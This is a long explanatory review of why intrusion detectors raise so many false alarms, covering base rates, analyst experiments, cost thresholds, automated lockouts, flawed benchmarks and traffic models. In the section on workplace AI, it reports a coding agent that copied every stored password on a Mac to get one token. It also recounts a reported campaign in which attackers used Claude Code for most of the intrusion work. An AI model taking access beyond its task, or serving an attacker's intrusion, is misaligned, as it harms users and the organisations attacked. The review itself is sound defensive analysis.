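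That may be one reason why estimates of queue size vary so much. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff for Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for SOCs, in which the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day. NCSA's analysts had more than a hundred times as many. In the same survey, respondents left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that one of these had later become a serious incident (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026).

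The 60% figure is compatible with very rare attacks. An organisation that gets 100 alerts a day and ignores 28 of them will ignore about 10,000 in a year. One real attack among those 10,000 would be enough for a respondent to answer yes.

### The rarity depends on what the team is looking for

The table applies Axelsson's calculation to these counts for a system that sorts alerts, such as a language-model agent. It gives the likelihood ratio the system needs for half of the alerts it flags to be real.

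| What counts as real | Share of alerts | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack or attempt, NCSA | 27% | 3 |
| Part of an incident carrying risk, managed provider | 0.25% | 400 |
| Part of a successful attack, NCSA | 0.008% | 13,000 |
| Part of a successful attack, managed provider | 0.001% | 85,000 |

The base-rate problem almost disappears if the team wants to know about every hostile act. Mediocre software could do the job, but it would produce thousands of alerts a day about failed scans. If the team wants only successful attacks, the base rate among alerts is similar to the 1 in 50,000 on Axelsson's hypothetical network, even though other detectors have already done a first round of filtering.

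The bottom two rows probably overstate the difficulty of the task, because they treat each alert as a separate decision. Catching any one of the 1,101 alerts from the NCSA break-in would have led analysts to the intruder, which is why some researchers prefer to count incidents. But the Bitcoin miner at NCSA set off only one alert, so a system that dismissed it would have missed the miner.

### Alerts that a company's own AI tools set off

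All of these counts end by mid-2023, before coding agents became common in offices. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It may read stored passwords, open outside connections, or download and run new programs, all of which intruders also do.

The largest count of the resulting alerts comes from Intezer, a vendor whose software sorts alerts automatically. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that some 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI in some way. These AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks.

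The 685% growth figure is questionable. The article gives it as the growth in both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts, and both can be true only if the total number of alerts stayed the same. The article also mentions 18-fold growth over six months. Some of the increase may come from customers Intezer added during the period. Even after this growth, AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of all alerts, and another 685% rise would bring their share to a little over 3%.

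The 0.02% amounts to about 15 alerts. Fishbein found no case in which a company's own AI agent had caused a break-in. The real attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies, such as a fake invitation to advertise on Google's Gemini. These would have been attacks whether or not the targeted company used AI, and they are in the count only because they mention AI.

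Most of the false alarms came from older rules that treat ordinary work by coding agents as an attack. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off ransomware alerts at several customers. More than half of the alerts the software rated "critical" came from one rule at one customer, where a developer's agent was using a standard Windows tool to set up its working environment.

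In terms of Bayes' theorem, these tools reduce the likelihood ratio of existing rules. Suppose a rule flags 80% of attacks and 1 in 100,000 harmless events. On Axelsson's network, about 62% of its alarms would be real. If coding agents made harmless events trigger the rule ten times as often, only 14% would be real, even with no change in how common attacks are or how many the rule catches.

Intezer's system judged 79.8% of these alerts benign, while Fishbein's later review classed 94.1% as noise. At least 14% of the alerts were therefore noise that the system had not recognised as harmless. It escalated only 5.4% of alerts to a person, so most of this unrecognised noise did not reach an analyst directly. Intezer's own staff carried out the review, and no outsider has checked their classifications.

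The 5.8% of alerts that Fishbein calls genuine risks, roughly 4,200, don't fit the usual distinction between real and false alarms. In one case, an agent needed a single access token and copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to get it. Many other alerts concerned agents that users had allowed to run any command without asking first. No attacker was involved, but a security team would want to know about these cases. A system that learned to dismiss every alert that didn't involve an attacker would hide them.

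### Attacks that use AI

Attackers use AI too, which could make attacks more common and so raise the base rate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

The number of targets in one campaign does not give a base rate, but the managed provider's figures can be used to estimate how large an increase in attacks would have to be to matter. If AI made successful hacks ten times as common at that provider, and each hack left the same number of traces as now, 1 alert in 8,500 would come from a successful hack. A system that sorted alerts one at a time would still need a likelihood ratio of about 8,500 for half of its flagged alerts to be real.

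AI may increase the number of failed attacks much faster than the number of successful ones. Automated attacks were already common before language models. Yang and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the addresses attacking NCSA that made enough connections to analyse belonged to botnets, because their connections came at suspiciously regular intervals. If AI agents add millions of attempts and most fail, a team that cares only about successful attacks will have even more attempts to ignore.

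AI can also help attackers trick people, and the resulting intrusions may be harder to detect on the network. Sophos, another security vendor, reports in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that criminals now advertise voice bots and AI-generated characters for romance fraud. It finds that AI has mostly added scale and fluent writing in many languages to old tricks. A thief who tricks a victim into giving up a password can log in as a legitimate user, as the attackers did in the four cases that NCSA's network alerts missed. More attacks of this kind could leave the share of real alerts almost unchanged.

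Attackers are also getting faster. Sophos says the time they take to exploit software flaws is shrinking faster than the time defenders take to patch them. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days. A team that takes a week to work through its alerts now has less chance of catching an attack in time, even if its detectors are as accurate as before.

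### Testing Axelsson's forecast

Axelsson expected logs to grow faster than intrusions. At NCSA, successful attacks did become less common. The centre recorded 227 between 2002 and early 2022, but only 11 in the last four years, a drop from about 13 a year to fewer than 3. It had strengthened its defences in 2010 and 2011, including by requiring a second proof of identity at login, but Yang and colleagues warn that other changes could explain the drop.

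At the managed provider, alerts and risky incidents rose together between 2010 and 2018, roughly in step with the number of customers. Vermeer and colleagues take this to mean that the average customer's exposure to threats stayed about the same. This does not support the idea that attacks are becoming a smaller share of alerts. But the forecast was about log records, and a provider that keeps rewriting its rules to limit noise could hold its number of alerts steady while its logs grew enormously. None of these studies tracked total log volume over time, so they cannot test that forecast.

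The forecast looks less accurate if failed attacks count as intrusions, as they did in Axelsson's example. He assumed two attempts a day at a small office with a couple of dozen users. From December 2020, attempts stopped by NCSA's blocking system accounted for about 6,800 alerts a day. NCSA has more than 17,000 users, but that is still several times as many per user. Scanning the whole internet is now so easy that attempts may well have grown as fast as the logs on machines that anyone can reach.

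The data on workplace AI fit the forecast better. Intezer reported that AI tools produced tens of thousands of new alerts in a few months, and its researchers traced no break-ins to the tools themselves.

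## How precise must alarms be before a team can act on them?

Most of the likelihood ratios so far assumed that half of all alarms should be real. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson based that figure on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took those studies to mean that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time it is wrong half the time, which would make 50% a lenient limit.

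The precision a team requires affects how good the detector has to be. If staff would accept nine false alarms for each real one, the likelihood ratio needed on Axelsson's network would fall from about 50,000 to about 5,600. A team could also set the limit on false alarms by its analysts' available hours or by the cost of each kind of mistake, instead of by what staff will tolerate, and these methods give very different answers.

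### What false alarms do to analysts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested Axelsson's figure on people. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, partly from computer security courses, to play junior analysts. Each alert reported "impossible travel", meaning that an account had signed in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. It also gave the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the chance that the user was on a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another city. A playbook explained how to weigh these details. Participants chose whether to escalate each alert, and nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

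Both groups saw 50 alerts, of which 25 (50%) were false in one group and 43 (86%) in the other. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, leaving 51 participants.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
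| Alerts judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The second group took about 40% longer and had much lower precision, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in detection was not.

Layman and Roden conclude that cutting false alarms to 50% would make analysts much more accurate. Their precision figures are weak support for this, because most of the drop in precision between the two groups comes from the base rate. An analyst who escalates 83% of real alerts and 21% of false ones would have 80% precision in the group with 50% false alarms and about 39% in the group with more. The two groups also got almost the same share of alerts right.

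The extra time is harder to explain. False alerts may take longer to judge, but the researchers had not yet checked this. The second group also saw fewer real attacks to learn from, and one member admitted to escalating doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The finding that detection held up is the least certain result. There were only 7 real alerts, so each miss lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The second group's mean was lower (69% against 78%), and 51 participants are too few to rule out a real loss. The task also lasted less than an hour, and 14% of the alerts in the queue were real, a far higher share than at NCSA or the managed security provider.

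People probably get worse at detecting attacks when attacks are as rare as they are in practice. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the share of such emails fell. The effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless, which may be why it did not appear at 86%. They also cite Dutt and colleagues, who in 2012 trained one group on alerts that were 52% real and another on alerts that were 12% real, then tested both on a set that was 32% real. The group trained on more real alerts caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

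People also respond less often to alarms they think are less reliable. In several experiments that Layman and Roden review, operators who heard that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it about that often. If only 1% of the alerts in a queue were real, an analyst who did this would ignore 99% of them, including nearly all of the real ones unless the details of each alert helped the analyst pick them out.

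*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that observers usually report fewer targets when targets are rare, but that some experiments have found the opposite. The direction of the effect depends partly on whether people learn if each answer was right, and security analysts often don't.

Analysts can differ a great deal on the same alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three working analysts went through the same unsorted queue. One escalated 62% of the alerts, another 24% and the third 17%, and they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. They had less than two seconds per decision on average, so these were snap judgments. Still, a team can't say what precision its analysts will tolerate if they disagree this much about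 what to escalate. None of these experiments found that 50% precision was a special threshold.

### What a team has time for

Hours are easier to measure than patience. The time that false alarms take up each day is:

analyst hours = events per day × false-alarm rate × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Real alarms usually add little to the total number of alarms. SecurityWeek gives the example of a research laboratory that receives about 250,000 emails a day. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 2,500 false alarms daily. Checking them at five minutes each would take 208 hours, or a full working day for 26 people.

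The same calculation in reverse gives an alert budget, the number of alerts a team has time to check. If the laboratory could spare one person for an hour a day, that person could check 12 alerts, so the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 1 in 21,000. If each check took 30 seconds instead of five minutes, that person could check 120 alerts, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 2,100. Making checks ten times faster helps as much as making the detector's false-alarm rate ten times lower. Software that gathers the evidence for each alert can therefore let a team tolerate a higher false-alarm rate, even if it doesn't improve detection.

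In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) built a detector for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to catch spearphishing, meaning emails written to trick a particular organisation's staff, in this case into typing their passwords into a fake page. The laboratory's security team said that 10 alerts a day would be very tolerable, since its analysts already handled a few hundred. Ho and colleagues designed the detector around that number. It compares each suspicious click on an emailed link with the past month's clicks, rather than with a fixed threshold, and raises an alert if the new one would rank among the 300 most suspicious.

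Over 1,232 days, the detector caught 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, including two successful ones that the laboratory had missed. Three standard anomaly-detection methods would have needed 91, 147 and 2,455 alerts a day to catch the same 17.

The detector typically raised 7 alerts a day, so the laboratory's staff would have looked at about 500 alerts for each campaign found. The staff reported that one analyst could still get through a month of alerts in under 15 minutes, even though this ratio is hopeless by Axelsson's standard. They dismissed 98% of alerts in about two seconds each after glancing at the subject line, sender and link. The rest took about 30 seconds each. These times come from a project in which staff labelled 15,521 alerts, and a few alerts scattered through a working day would probably take longer. The detection rate of 17 out of 19 campaigns is probably also too high,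 because the researchers found some of the 19 with earlier versions of the detector. An attack that no version flagged and nobody reported would not be counted.

Logins are harder to check than emails because analysts can't dismiss them by reading a subject line. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks for attackers moving from machine to machine inside the file-storage company Dropbox. It searches the logins for anyone who switches to another person's account and reaches a machine that their own account could not. Clear cases always raise an alert. When the logs don't show who was behind a login, the system scores how unusual the path is and keeps these alerts to 5 a day.

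Hopper raised about 9 false alarms a day over 13 months at Dropbox and caught 309 of 327 attacks. The previous best system would have needed nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch as many. Of the 327 attacks, 326 were simulations that the researchers added to the logs, and the other was an exercise by Dropbox's own testers. Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind in the period, so apart from the exercise, all of Hopper's roughly 3,560 alerts on genuine activity counted as false, and its precision on real attacks was zero.

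With a larger budget of 11 alerts a day for unclear cases, Hopper would have caught nine of the simulated attacks it missed. The other nine went undetected because the logs had the wrong owner or type for a machine, which no increase in the budget would fix.

Both systems show that a team can work with a detector whose alerts are almost all false, as long as it raises few false alerts per day. There may be no single precision or number of alerts that suits every team. For example, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as occurring when measures such as the share of alerts nobody investigates exceed limits that each site sets for itself.

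Teams that get more alerts than they can investigate often narrow the rules that cause the excess. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes this from triage, which affects only the alerts in front of the analyst. An exclusion written into a rule is permanent, so an attack that falls within it next year will raise no alert.

Hiring more analysts has a drawback too, because analysts make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a detector that catches 98.4% of attacks and analysts who judge 90% of alerts correctly. When the analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the share of harmless activity that the organisation wrongly acts on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss one real alert in ten. These results are calculated from an assumed 90% accuracy, though the participants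 in Layman and Roden's experiment did no better than that.

### What each mistake costs

A team's budget determines how many alerts it can read. To decide whether they are worth reading, the team needs to compare the consequences of investigating a false alarm with those of ignoring a real attack.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting costs F if the alarm is false, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the alarm costs M if it is real, for an average of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

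act when p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that checking an alert takes an analyst ten minutes and costs $10, and that a missed break-in costs $50,000. The precision threshold is then 10 / 50,010, or about 1 in 5,000. The detector with 2% precision, which Axelsson expected everyone to ignore, has about 100 times the required precision. At the managed security provider, only 1 in 85,000 alerts came from a successful hack, so at these costs the average alert fell below the threshold and the analysts were right not to investigate every one.

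In terms of odds, acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the odds of an attack before the alarm, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, exceed F / M. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, a detector on Axelsson's network needs a likelihood ratio of only about 100 to be worth using, compared with 50,000 for half of its alarms to be real. A detector with a ratio of 100 that caught every attack would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take ten people working full time, but Axelsson's office had one security officer, who also had other duties.

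The conflict arises because the rule assumes an analyst is always free to check an alert. When the queue is full, checking one alert means another goes unread. A team that can't hire more analysts does best to rank its alerts and work down the list until it runs out of time. The detectors at Berkeley and Dropbox work roughly this way.

Jacob Ulvila and John Gaffney brought this kind of decision theory to intrusion detection in 2001. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), they reject the idea of a required false-alarm rate, which they attribute to Axelsson among others. They argue that each organisation should choose the setting with the lowest expected cost, given how often attacks occur and how much each mistake costs.

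Ulvila and Gaffney's main example is a detector much like one from the 1998 DARPA contest, on a network where about 1 session in 15,000 is an attempted intrusion and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At its strictest setting, the detector catches 60% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000. At its most sensitive useful setting, it catches 72% with a rate of 15 in 100,000. About 66% of alarms are real at the strict setting and only 24% at the sensitive one. But by their formula the strict setting costs about 40% more overall, so a team that insisted on Axelsson's threshold of 50% real alarms would lose money.

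Their method also shows when to ignore the detector. With these costs, the best policy would be never to respond to an alarm if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million were an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 1 in 140 were.

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) extends this to teams that are unsure of the numbers. As attacks become rarer or false alarms more expensive, the cheapest setting becomes stricter, until the cheapest choice is to raise no alarms at all. The detector is then not worth running, and the organisation must hire more people or buy a better detector. The exception is a network, such as a government's, where a missed intrusion does so much damage that sorting through the false alarms is still worthwhile.

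Cárdenas and colleagues also warn against aiming for precision alone, since a detector can approach perfect precision by flagging almost nothing. They suggest plotting the detection rate against precision for several base rates. This is easier to read than an ROC curve, where few people could tell whether a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is much better than 0.5%. Since attackers can change how often they attack and how well they hide, they also suggest comparing detectors by their worst cost across a plausible range of conditions, rather than their cost under the single best guess.

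The rule depends on knowing the costs, which Ulvila and Gaffney concede companies rarely share. The cost of a false alarm includes the analyst's time and the slowdown of users' systems during the investigation. The cost of a miss can range from restoring one machine to shutting down a power grid. A tenfold error in M changes the threshold about tenfold, so the rule is more useful for ruling out 50% as far too strict for an ordinary investigation than for choosing between 0.02% and 0.2%.

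The rule also needs an accurate value of p, and an alert's confidence score may not be accurate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, first adjust a model's scores so that, for example, about 9% of alerts with a score of 9% are real. They count a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 / 11, or 9.09%. In their simulation, this threshold led to far lower total losses than escalating only alerts with scores above 70%, as an overly trusting analyst might. They also add a safety rule that escalates any alert scored between 45% and 55%, but it has no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates those alerts. The study used a public benchmark and no human analysts.

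### Locking the account automatically

Sending an alert to an analyst causes little disruption. Locking the account immediately can stop a thief within seconds, but a false alarm can keep a payroll clerk from working on payday.

The cost rule still applies, with different values for F and M. F is now the cost of locking out an innocent user. M is now only the damage a thief could do before an analyst looks at the alert, rather than the cost of the whole break-in, because without an automatic lock an analyst would usually look a little later. The cost of investigating cancels out because somebody has to investigate in either case. The table uses invented but plausible costs.

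| Decision | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of holding back if it is real | Act when the chance it is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the alert to an analyst instead of ignoring it | $10 | $50,000 | 0.02% |
| Lock a clerk's account when an analyst is free within minutes | $500 | $50 | 91% |
| Lock it when an analyst is an hour away | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Lock it when nobody is on duty until Monday | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
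| Disconnect a vital server when an analyst is an hour away | $50,000 | $2,000 | 96% |

The precision needed to justify automatically locking the same account ranges from 2.4% to 91%, depending on how soon a person would get to the alert. A well-staffed team has little reason to lock accounts automatically unless it is nearly certain. A small company with nobody on duty at night might reasonably accept many mistakes, but perhaps not as many as the table suggests. At the 2.4% threshold, it would lock out about 40 innocent people for every thief, and somebody would probably switch the feature off, as Target's staff did with automatic deletion.

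A team can also wait briefly for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long to wait after an alarm before responding. In the paper's simulations, a simplified version of this waiting policy did better than locking a user out after a fixed number of alarms.

Government advice on automatic responses urges caution but offers few specifics. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian and US cyber security agencies and their partners, has a section on the risks. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software carries out such responses. *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR*, an article by the vendor ContraForce, quotes the guidance as warning that a badly configured platform "may misidentify regular user or system behavior as an event or incident" and isolate the user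 or system. That warning is about configuration and gives no level of precision.

Microsoft's Defender software can disable accounts and cut off devices during an attack without human approval. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher, measured on customers' real data. It tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, and a customer's security team can undo any action. Microsoft says the newer ability to isolate a whole device applies only to workstations and ends automatically after a set time. At the direct-selling company QNET, a compromised computer was isolated 128 seconds after the first alert.

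A 99% cut-off for each action would make sense only if a wrongful lock did 99 times as much harm as waiting for an analyst. Such a cut-off seems too strict for a workstation that a technician can reconnect in minutes. It may make more sense for a vendor, whose customers will blame it for every wrongful shutdown but may never learn which attacks it could have stopped sooner.

A detector that judged single events on Axelsson's network would need a likelihood ratio of about 5 million to be 99% precise. Microsoft's software instead combines signals from email, accounts and devices, and judges the incident as a whole. Microsoft measured the software's 99% precision itself, and its own models and experts decide which actions were correct. The measurement covers only the cases in which the software acted, so a product could reach that figure by acting only on the most blatant attacks. Neither of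 Microsoft's descriptions gives the share of attacks that trigger an automatic response.

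## Why do good test scores not carry over to real networks?

The calculations so far treat a detector's false-alarm rate as known, but a security team knows only the rate measured in a test, and a detector that has learned from data usually does worse on a live network. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran five published detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services. On one computer whose activity kept changing, three of the five flagged more than 23% of harmless items with no attack under way, whereas Axelsson's network needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

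### Test data that made attacks easy to spot

Much of the early research relied on the simulated Air Force traffic from the DARPA contests. Software had generated most of the harmless traffic, and John McHugh objected in a 2000 critique that the organisers had not shown it would cause false alarms as often as real traffic does. A false-alarm rate measured on such data depends on the traffic generator as well as the detector.

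In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more specific fault in the 1999 DARPA data. Every internet packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router it passes through, and some values of this counter appeared only in attack traffic. A learning program could detect those attacks from the counter values, which reflected how the organisers had set up their machines, not how the attacks worked.

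For the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest in 1999, the organisers turned the 1998 DARPA traffic into about five million connection records, which machine-learning papers kept using for well over a decade. About 80% of the training records were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 80%. Tavallaee and colleagues reported in 2009 that about three-quarters of the records were duplicates, which let a few attacks that generated many records dominate the scores.

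Test sets with far too many attacks are still common. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) deliberately balances attack and harmless records to keep differences between its two data sets from distorting the comparison of models. It warns against taking its precision figures as estimates for a real network. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, 99% of its alarms are real on a test set that is half attacks, but 0.2% would be real on Axelsson's network.

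### Why the task suits machine learning badly

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, even though researchers had published so many. They argued that the difficulty lay in the task itself.

Machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter has plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike any it has seen, usually from examples of normal activity alone. That works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that normal traffic varies enormously, even from hour to hour on a single network.

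Mistakes also have worse consequences than in most successful uses of machine learning. If a bookshop's website recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. Finally, an anomaly detector reports only that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful, which depends on what the organisation allows. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.

Language models have weakened the last of these objections, because they can explain in words why a command looks malicious and can read an organisation's policies. The harm from mistakes has not changed, since it depends on the base rate and on the consequences of an intrusion. Experiments are needed to find out whether newer models cope better with the variety of normal traffic.

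### Ten common mistakes

Some of the gap between test scores and performance on real networks comes from how researchers run their tests. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) listed ten pitfalls and checked for them in 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three.

The most common problem was unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Another 73% had data snooping, in which a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use, such as records from after the date of the attack. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, and more than half tested only in a laboratory.

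The base-rate fallacy was fully present in only three of the 30 papers (10%). Including partial cases, each of the ten pitfalls affected at least 17% of the papers, so the fallacy affected at least five. This is fewer than one might expect after two decades of citing Axelsson, but a paper that reports only accuracy or the area under a ROC curve can avoid misinterpreting the base rate by never discussing it. *NetVAD* (2026) criticises earlier work on detecting unknown attacks for reporting only such overall scores, which don't show how a detector behaves at a threshold a team could use. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security research.

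The sample has limits. Only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion detection, and the reviewers chose papers that they considered representative.

Arp and colleagues also showed how much a pitfall can matter. They compared Kitsune, a well-known detector made of 13 small neural networks, with a trivial detector they wrote, using Kitsune's own recording of the Mirai malware spreading among nine smart devices. Kitsune calculates 115 measurements for each packet. The trivial detector counts packets in a 10-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high or low. With the false-alarm rate held at 1 in 1,000, Kitsune detected 88% of the malicious packets and the trivial detector 99.6%.

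The staged infection was so obvious that any method could find it, and all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that counting packets is a good defence or that a complicated model is useful. Nobody would have noticed this flaw without the trivial packet-counting detector for comparison.

### Twenty years of reported rates

Even on favourable data, the false-alarm rates that Erbacher reviewed had fallen by at most a factor of ten in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson's paper. The volume of network data grew by much more in that time, so a typical published detector would now raise more false alarms per day than its predecessors did.

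Progress is hard to measure because researchers calculate false alarm and detection rates in different ways. Erbacher found at least five formulas called "false alarm rate". One review compared the detection rates of three papers, although each had calculated its rate differently.

Erbacher also complained that papers report the number of false positives without examining them. A high rate may be tolerable if most are duplicates or cases an analyst could dismiss at a glance. He wrote that researchers often assume that most are, but never check.

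### What the labels leave out

A test set needs a label for every item, usually "attack" or "harmless". Nearly all of the alerts at NCSA would have been hard to label this way, because they were attack attempts, benign triggers or unexplained alerts. A benchmark made by staging attacks on a quiet network contains few of these, since there are no hired testers looking for holes and no constant scanning from hundreds of thousands of addresses. A detector can therefore score perfectly without being tested on the alerts that fill a real queue.

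Researchers can also make a test easier by removing the unclear cases. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, left out programs that an attack had touched but that had no confirmed part in it. This was reasonable, because counting them as malicious or benign would have rewarded or punished detectors on weak evidence. But a detector on a live network has to judge such programs, which is why Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from test data.

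Even specialists label the same attack very differently. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, compared two published lists of attack items for CADETS, a recording from a DARPA exercise. One list contains 12,852 items and the other 46, out of about 357,000, so the base rate is 3.6% on the first list and 0.013% on the second. The same alarms from one detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 94% by the longer list and below 0.1% by the shorter one.

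### Networks that keep changing

A detector compares new activity with what it learned earlier, so it becomes less accurate as the network changes. Researchers call this drift. New software, staff and working habits all cause it, as do the coding agents that set off older rules at Intezer's customers.

Activity on real computers changes more than activity in test recordings. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of each program's log records that were of a kind not seen before. In the DARPA test recordings, this share was less than a fifth for over 96% of programs. On a real computer, it was less than a fifth for only about 65% of programs, and for about 20% all the records were of a new kind. One false alarm occurred because a user downloaded many images during an online meeting, which that user had never done before.

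Detectors also perform worse when moved to another computer. When Xiao and colleagues trained their five detectors on one Windows machine and tested them on another, the average area under the ROC curve fell from 87% to 60%, not much better than guessing. *IDSMorph* (2026) reports that rival detectors moved to a new network had false-positive rates above 45%, even after some retraining on data from that network. The paper promotes a competing system, so the rivals may not have had the best possible settings.

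Some changes in the data lower a classifier's score much more than others. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, a 2026 simulator paper, describes a classifier that kept over 90% of its F1 score when the timing of actions became more realistic or the data set grew, but lost 69% of it when the mix of traffic shifted towards look-ups of internet addresses. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate, and is low if either is low.

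Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but it can teach a detector to treat an ongoing attack as normal. In one of the real attacks Xiao and colleagues studied, the intruder had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the training data for "normal" activity included the theft of information. One of the five detectors still caught the attack, because the intruder's programs were rare even in the training data. The others did little better than guessing.

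Recordings from a single week cannot test for drift. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) introduces a test set of real traffic between Japan and the United States, sampled in 2011, 2016 and 2021. A deep neural network kept its performance better across those years than decision trees and other traditional methods, which is some evidence that larger models degrade more slowly.

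### Have larger models closed the gap?

Since about 2022, researchers have tried to repeat the success of language models with network traffic. They train a model on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, typically by hiding parts of it and having the model fill them in, and then adapt it to a specific task with labelled examples. Most re-tests of these models have them identify which website or app produced encrypted traffic. These re-tests provide little evidence about false alarms, but they test whether such a model learns anything general.

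Published accuracy at identifying websites from network traffic reached 98%. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found that most of this accuracy came from how researchers had divided the data. Many had split the packets from a single conversation between two computers across the training and test sets. Those packets share values that the computers picked at random when they connected, so a model can match them without using any information about the website. When Zhao and colleagues kept each conversation entirely in one set, accuracy barely reached 40%. A simple conventional model matched or beat the best pre-trained one.

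Network addresses and port numbers are another shortcut. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, found that leaving them in raised one model's score from 60% to 85% and another's from 74% to 93%. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that removing such shortcuts lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Encryption also limits what a model can learn, because well-encrypted data looks random. Under the current standard, TLS 1.3, only the length of an encrypted message is left to learn from, according to Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*. Their review found that most classifiers said to work on encrypted traffic had trained on unencrypted traffic, because the data sets were old. Liu and colleagues scrambled parts of the data to test where the useful information lies. Accuracy fell from 90% to 61% when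 they scrambled the first packet, which is partly unencrypted, but only to 89% when they scrambled the next four. A larger model using the same packets can't overcome this lack of information, which is the limit Helman and Liepins described.

Still, some of the early failures had causes other than a lack of information. In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) found that four of these models gave nearly identical internal descriptions to very different traffic. Correcting this raised F1 scores by up to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, with no change to the models' design. Liu and colleagues combined two models that each learn by predicting single bytes of traffic, and trained them to give matching descriptions of the same traffic. With the shortcuts removed, the combined model beat conventional methods by 6 to 31 percentage points on four tasks. It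 did less well on traffic from Tor, an anonymity network that hides more of the information.

Other studies also favour larger models. *One task to rule them all* (2025) reports that models with far more parameters than they needed generalised better. In *Traffic-MoE* (2026), a large model built for security traffic beat its closest rival by 32% to 60% on test data from a later period, and also did well when half of the subtypes were missing from its training. The model's own developers ran this test. A model can also beat weak rivals by a large margin and still have a false-alarm rate far too high for a real network.

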